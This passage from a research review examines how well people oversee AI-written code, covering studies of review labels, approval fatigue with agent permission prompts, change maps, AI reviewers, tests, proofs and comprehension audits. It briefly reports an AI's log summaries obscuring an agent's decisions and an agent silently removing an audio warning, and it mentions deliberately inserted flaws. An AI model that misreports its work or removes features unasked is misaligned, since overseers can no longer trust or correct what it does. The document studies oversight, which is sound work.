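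However, the informed group also seemed to use Copilot more during the repairs (11.2 times per task against 6.1, p = .09), so some of its advantage may have come from the tool. The success rate also combines finding a bug with fixing it, and a reviewer only has to find it. Because the label was true, it could have helped people who knew what mistakes to expect from an AI, which a false label couldn't do. But 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before and probably had few expectations about it.

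### Whether a label changes what reviewers catch

The most direct evidence comes from *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 people accepted or rejected a suggested revision to some code. The revision was correct for some people and incorrect for others, and its label attributed it to either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but the complexity of the code did. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

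Rejecting a wrong suggestion is similar to catching a flaw, but easier in one respect because the reviewer already knows which lines to judge. Together with the eye-tracking results, this gives a reason for caution about the extra time, because Khojah and colleagues' participants slowed down most on complex code, where Singh and colleagues' reviewers were also most likely to approve a mistake.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed four pieces of code whose descriptions stated whether the author had used AI. These statements made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they wrote. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the paper does not report how many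 the engineers found. The number of comments doesn't show this, because a comment about a variable name counts as much as one about a bug.

Some engineers may not have noticed the statement about AI, and the researchers did not check. Another possible explanation is that the engineers were familiar with AI, since 98% of them used it to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves rated authors who had used it as less competent.

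A label can still affect a close decision. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 125 students and professionals choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. LLMs had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a human had written one of the two. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. Participants had already read both fixes, so this result concerns preference and not how the label affects reading.

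On this evidence, labelling a change as AI-written has a small and uncertain effect on what reviewers catch. Security instructions have a much larger effect, probably because they specify what to look for and the label doesn't. Khojah and colleagues make a similar point about company policies, which often tell staff to check AI-written code carefully without explaining how.

### The prompt as a statement of intention

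Khojah and colleagues' label also included the prompt, and 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used it. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between prompt and code to check whether the AI had produced what someone had asked for. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was meant to do. Two did both.

A reviewer can use the prompt to form an expected solution, because it records what somebody wanted, which code often does not. One prompt was to convert Celsius to Kelvin, but the comment inside the function described a conversion to Fahrenheit. Comparing the two reveals the mismatch, although the function's name does too.

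A prompt is much less useful for constraints that the prompter left out. Tang and colleagues used one that asked Copilot for code to create a lion in a zoo program, given only the lion's name. In Python, with made-up values, the result would look roughly like this:

```python
class Lion(Mammal):
    def __init__(self, name):
        self.name = name
        self.feather_color = "yellow"
        self.status = "Endangered"
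```

This code meets the prompt's requirement, since it needs only a name, but it contains two mistakes. Lions have fur, not feathers, which any reader knows. The conservation status should be "Vulnerable", but that rule was only in the separate instructions for the task. A reviewer who had the prompt but not the instructions could find that the code matched the request and approve it with the wrong status.

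Similarly, someone who asks an AI for the phone-number command in the personnel database may not know about the change counter and so won't mention it. The resulting code can fully match the prompt and still lose the new number.

Prompts also vary in how much they specify. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed more than eight hours of recordings of programmers who built software mainly by talking to an AI. The programmers' prompts mixed vague requests with detailed technical specifications. If a prompt doesn't mention a constraint, a reviewer can't tell whether the prompter considered it unimportant, took it for granted or never thought of it. In a long session, the requirements are spread over many messages, so Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the whole conversation and making it available to reviewers who want it.

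Even a complete prompt records only what the prompter wanted. If the prompter misunderstood what the business needs, the code may match the prompt exactly and still not meet that need, and a reviewer who treats the prompt as the requirement will find nothing wrong.

### What a colleague can add

A colleague can usually explain why they wrote something. One of Tang and colleagues' participants said, "I can ask a human coder about their ideas," but did not know how Copilot arrived at its code. Newer assistants readily answer questions about their code, though a plausible answer may not be the actual reason. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that kept logs of its AI sessions. The AI's summaries of these logs left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

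Reviewers also make assumptions about why code was written a certain way. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, Copilot had written the sample answers directly into the program, and a puzzled participant at first thought the numbers must have a special meaning. By contrast, a game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study would assume "there's probably a reason behind it" if a person had written strangely complex code, but would just find the same code strange if it came from an AI. Reviewers can miss a flaw if they assume the code has a reason behind it, or remove something the program needs if they assume it doesn't.

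A colleague also has a track record. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review changes written by people and by AI. They said they relied less on the author's record and more on the prompt writer's expertise when the change was AI-written. About 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. If they do reason this way, they are doing much of what building a situation model requires. But these are self-reports, and Khojah and colleagues' participants described more thorough reviews than their eye movements showed.

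Losing the track record may also have a benefit. Butler and colleagues also varied the author's job title, and engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it. In Khojah and colleagues' study, some participants admitted to reviewing senior colleagues' changes less thoroughly. Reviewers may not defer to an AI in this way, at least until they come to trust a particular model as they do a senior colleague.

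Finally, a colleague can answer for the change after it goes into use. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% said that unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. Naming the prompter as the responsible author establishes who must answer for the change, but that person may be unable to, since people often know less about code that an AI wrote for them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes between knowing where code came from and having someone who can answer for it. Reviewers might benefit from session logs, records of the reasons for a change or evidence that a person has tested the code, but according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), researchers have not yet established which of these improves a review.

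## What this predicts for people who oversee AI through its code

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing. Infobae covered the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, AI writes at least 75% of new code at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

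Nobody can read that much code carefully. At the pace of Burkhardt and colleagues' experiment (550 lines in 35 minutes), a reviewer in 2024 who had to read 200 lines a day from one colleague would need about 13 minutes. Forty-five times as many lines would take nine and a half hours a day.

These figures don't show how much of the code goes unread. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people write fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grows. That could mean people are reading less carefully, although some of the new lines may need less comment.

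### Four oversight tasks

People who oversee an AI through its code may be doing quite different jobs. The table gives a prediction for each of four.

| Task | Purpose it sets | Likely understanding | Flaws likely to get through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's edits as they appear | Keep the work moving | Fragments of a textbase | Many kinds, especially flaws that arise from several edits together | Direct for missed dangers, inference for the kinds of flaw |
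| Reviewing a finished change | Decide whether to accept it | A textbase of the diff, and a situation model only as good as the description | Omissions, conflicts with unchanged code, misunderstood goals | Mostly inference from human-written code |
| Auditing for security | Find vulnerabilities | A detailed textbase of code that looks sensitive | Vulnerabilities with no familiar form, and perhaps ordinary bugs | Direct for human-written code, inference for AI-written code |
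| Taking over the code to extend it | Make something new work | A situation model of the parts the extension depends on | Flaws in the other parts | Some direct evidence on understanding, inference for the flaws |

These predictions are about accidental flaws and may not hold for flaws that an AI inserts deliberately. They also assume that people adopt the purpose they are given, which readers don't always do.

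### Approving edits as they appear

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe.

The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

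The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and they were judging commands rather than edits to code. But a faulty edit is probably harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command, because the command fits in one prompt and a user can often see the danger without knowing what the program is for.

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. A plan describes what the agent will do, so users can compare it with what they want, whereas a command shows a single operation without its purpose. Some of these rejections may only be requests for small adjustments, though, and plans may be wrong more often than commands.

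Approving edits separately creates a further problem. Suppose an agent turns the client-orders program into a monthly report in two steps. The first edit moves the starting value of `total` to the top of the file:

```diff
+ total = 0
  orders = [10, 0, 20, 0, 30]
- clients = total = inactive = 0
+ clients = inactive = 0
```

The program still prints 20. The second edit puts the calculation into a function:

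```diff
- orders = [10, 0, 20, 0, 30]
- clients = inactive = 0
+ def monthly_report(orders):
+     global total
+     clients = inactive = 0
```

Each edit looks reasonable, but together they create the leftover total, which makes the second month's figure wrong. To notice this, the user has to remember the first edit while reading the second and think about what happens when the program runs again. Nobody appears to have tested how often users miss flaws like this.

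Many users don't look at individual steps. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The Decoder reports that in another Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent even more freedom. Balepur and colleagues found that students who let edits through automatically also understood their code less well.

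Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default used an automatic classifier that checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the article doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in that experiment. Even so, the gap is very large, and the case for relying on a person's attention for this task is weak.

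### Reviewing a finished change

Someone who reviews the finished monthly report sees both edits at once, which makes the leftover total easier to find. The reviewer is supposed to decide whether the team should accept the change, but might check only whether it looks normal.

AI-written code could make that more likely because it tends to look tidy. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' discussions, reports the view that polished code passes review faster because reviewers give it less attention. Practitioners also complain that AI-written code comes without reasons for its design and that they have nobody to ask for them. But these are opinions, and reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment spent more time on complex code when they thought an AI had written it.

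A reviewer can get a textbase from the diff but has to learn the purpose elsewhere. If the description is vague, the reviewer can therefore miss the wrong divisor, and the diff for the phone-number command doesn't show that the change counter is missing. This prediction relies on studies of human-written code, in which omissions and flaws that depended on distant code were hard to find. No published experiment appears to have measured both what reviewers of AI-written changes understood and which flaws they missed.

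### Auditing for security

Security auditors have something definite to look for. Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities roughly tripled the share who found at least one planted flaw, so auditors should be good at finding weak hash functions and SQL injection. But they may overlook the unchecked quantity, because it has no familiar form.

The phone-number command could also pass a security audit, because it contains no password, query or log, and losing a user's new phone number is not an attack.

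These predictions should also hold for AI-written code if it contains the same kinds of vulnerability as human-written code, though they have not been tested on it. Automatic tools are likely to be best at finding flaws with a familiar form. As these tools improve, human auditors will be needed mainly to find flaws that depend on what the values mean, where looking for familiar patterns helps least.

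### Taking over the code to extend it

Of the four tasks, extending a program is the closest to reading to do. How much the programmer has to understand depends on the extension. A programmer who adds an average for each region to the client-orders report has to decide which clients to count, and will probably discover the wrong divisor. A programmer who adds a currency sign only has to find the line that prints.

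After building their game, the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment had to work without the agent to add a new way to win, colour the players' symbols and provide a reset button. Colouring the symbols requires little knowledge of the game's rules, but a reset button has to restore every value that changes during play, including how many symbols the current player has already placed. The students answered the comprehension questions before this work, so the experiment can't show whether extending the code improved their understanding. The evidence that it might comes from studies of human-written programs, mainly from the novices in Burkhardt and colleagues' reuse group.

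If an agent also writes the extension, the person has less reason to build a situation model. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers used a coding agent to extend an open-source program three times, each time building on the previous extension. Everyone passed every test on all three tasks, but the typical score was about 6 out of 16 points when they then answered questions about the features they had just added.

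### Showing people the structure of a change

Chou and colleagues tested a possible remedy, a graph of the program's main functions and their relationships that highlighted the parts the agent was changing. Eight of the developers had the graph, and the other eight had only the chat. The graph made almost no difference to the overall score, with medians of 6.0 and 5.5.

The two groups seem to have learned different things, however. Each group earned 44 points in total. The graph group earned 37 for relationships between parts of the program and 7 for exact locations in the code, while the chat group earned 27 and 17. Knowing how the parts work together is closer to a situation model, and knowing where a line is is closer to a textbase. But the groups were so small that the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. People could also look at the graph while answering, so some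 may have read the relationships off the screen.

The clearest difference was in speed. The chat group took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the graph group hardly slowed down. All eight people in the graph group said they had accepted some changes without really checking them.

In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea for a week with 12 developers working on their own projects. Their tool draws a map of the program after each of the agent's changes and marks which parts are new, modified or gone. One developer had asked an agent to make an app "more robust". The map showed that something had disappeared, and the developer discovered that the agent had removed an audio warning. Another had asked an agent to split a program into modules but became suspicious when the map showed no new parts, and the program turned out to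 be broken.

Both developers knew what they expected, and the map let them compare it with what the agent had done. The second case is encouraging because the flaw was partly an omission, and students in the Strathclyde experiments found omissions hard to detect with every reading method. A map would not necessarily expose the missing change counter. It might show the new phone-number command connected to the records but not to the code that saves them. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to know that the command should connect to both.

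Ten of the 12 developers said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding, and two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test understanding or count the flaws people caught. Greater confidence is weak evidence of better understanding, since Pennington suspected that some of her programmers were overconfident.

### Explanations and review comments from an AI

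A reviewer can also ask an AI to explain the code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read six short Java programs, three with help from Google's Gemini and three without. As they read, a small motor on each student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower responses suggest that reading the code is taking more mental effort.

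Students' responses were 11.2% slower with Gemini, although the students didn't rate the work as more demanding. Their responses were still 6.9% slower during the later quiz, when nobody had AI. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 after working with AI and 3.23 after working without it, but students got full marks on about half the programs, so the quiz was too easy to show much benefit.

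About a quarter of the students mainly read the AI's explanation instead of the code. A reviewer who does this could miss a mistake even if the explanation is accurate. If the client-orders program divides by the wrong number, "it prints the average order per client" is an accurate explanation of the code. It describes only what the code does, even though it sounds like a purpose, so it can't show that the company wanted something else.

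AI-written review comments have a different effect, because they tell people where to look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started with no comments, a third with comments by GPT-4, and a third with comments that covered every planted issue. The researchers presented the last set of comments as AI-generated too.

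GPT-4's comments narrowed where reviewers looked. Reviewers who started with them commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who started without them. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines either way, so the comments mainly led reviewers to choose more similar lines. A second reviewer would then add less to what the first had found.

GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers who had these comments found a median of 50%, the same as reviewers without any comments. They reported more minor issues but did not save time. Reviewers who had the complete set of comments found nearly all the issues, but they did not save time either.

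Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2024, so their comments should be closer to the complete set. Narrowing then matters less for flaws the AI reports, but people may be even less likely to find the ones it misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. Developers may not like waiting, since those at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to get the AI's review first in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

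Extra material also takes time to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which an AI wrote fixes for reviewers' comments. Review time rose by 5.5%, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The increase disappeared when Meta hid the fixes unless reviewers chose to open them.

### Remedies that follow from the theory

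If purpose affects what people understand, giving reviewers a better task may help more than giving them more information. For example, they could predict what a program will do before they read it. For the client-orders program, they would write down what it should print for the orders 10, 0, 20, 0 and 30. They would have to choose between 12 and 20, and if they chose correctly, running the program would expose the wrong divisor. The Bosch inspectors who wrote test cases and other intermediate results did something similar and found more defects than inspectors with checklists. Nobody appears to have tested prediction on AI-written code.

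Reviewers could also make a small modification before they approve a change. This would take too long for every change, and the modification would have to depend on the program's purpose, since adding a currency sign teaches almost nothing. Balepur and colleagues had students modify AI-written code, but only to measure their understanding. They also found that students understood their code better when the agent had written it more simply. This is only an association, but asking agents for simpler code may be a quicker remedy.

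A third remedy, stating the intended goal beside the code, has come closest to being properly tested. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that infers the goal of an AI-written change, mainly from the developer's conversation with the agent. The system then describes the code in words and scores how far that description differs from the goal, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100. Engineers approved 101 of the 112 goal summaries they rated.

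Between two versions of a change, authors who saw the score reduced the difference by 5.76 points more than those who didn't (one-sided p = .026). The more usual two-sided test would give about .05. The authors had also chosen whether to use the interface that displayed the score, so those who saw it may have been more careful anyway.

The score is only as good as the stated goal, so even the faulty phone-number command could score almost perfectly. Meta also lets some authors approve their own changes with the help of this system. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to those changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Both rates are low, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

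Teams could also split a review by purpose, with one person checking security and another checking whether the change does what the business needs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the changes prompted by review concern maintainability and 25% functional defects. The two kinds require different understanding of the code, so a reviewer who looks for both may spend most of their time on maintainability. Experiments that asked each inspector to look for one class of defect had mixed results, and none appears to have used AI-written code.

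### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

People may not need to understand AI-written code if machines can check it. Anthropic's data support this argument for dangerous commands. Whether it holds for whole programs depends on what each checking method compares the code with.

A test compares the program's output with an expected answer for particular inputs. Someone has to supply that answer:

```python
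assert average_order([10, 0, 20, 0, 30]) == 20
assert average_order([10, 0, 20, 0, 30]) == 12
```

The correct program passes the first test, and the program with the wrong divisor passes the second. If an AI writes both the program and its test from a request for "the average order size", both may divide by 12. The developers in Chou and colleagues' study had tests that other people had written, so they could pass all of them while knowing little about their own features.

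A machine-checked proof is much stronger, because it covers every possible input. But it compares the program with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Two possible specifications for the average are

average × number of clients = total ordered

average × number of clients who ordered something = total ordered

The program with the wrong divisor meets the first specification, so a proof that it does would be correct. Proofs can still save people a lot of reading. If there were a proof that the program met the second specification, nobody would have to check the loop for a skipped record or the subtraction for a wrong operator. To prove that the program always produces an answer, someone would also have to decide what it should print in a month without orders.

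An AI reviewer can read far more code than a person and could find the change counter without a particular reason to look for it, but it may not comment on the right things. In Maddila and colleagues' data, security accounted for 2.0% of comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer and 19.1% of comments from people. For correctness, the shares were 25.5% and 44.4%. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human sample included only comments that had led to a change in the code, while the AI sample also included comments that engineers had ignored. Engineers acted on the AI's comments about security and correctness at rates similar to those for human comments.

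In a survey of 100 developers at five companies (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026, *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*), one developer worried that an AI would not catch a mistake "because it generated it". A different model might catch it. But if the request doesn't say which clients to include, a second model has no more information than the first, unless it can find the answer in other documents or ask somebody.

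So someone still has to know that the company wants the average for clients who ordered something, and check this against the request, the expected answers or the specification. That person needs a situation model, but may not have to read the code line by line. They also need to know enough about how the program runs to notice what the checks leave out. For instance, a test that runs the monthly report only once can't reveal the leftover total.

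Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless". That goes too far for a program proven to meet a specification that the approver understands. The claim is more convincing for programs checked only by a limited set of tests, where the approver may not know which behaviour is untested.

They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from an AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until someone can. Auditors would not have to examine everything. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, the chance that 17 randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

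1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99%

If only 5% would fail, the same level of certainty would take 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime that requires such a demonstration before development can continue, and they have not tested whether audits improve understanding. The prospect of an audit would give developers a reason to understand code that already works. Announcing a quiz did not close the gap between Shen and Tamkin's two groups, but their participants did not risk having a release blocked.
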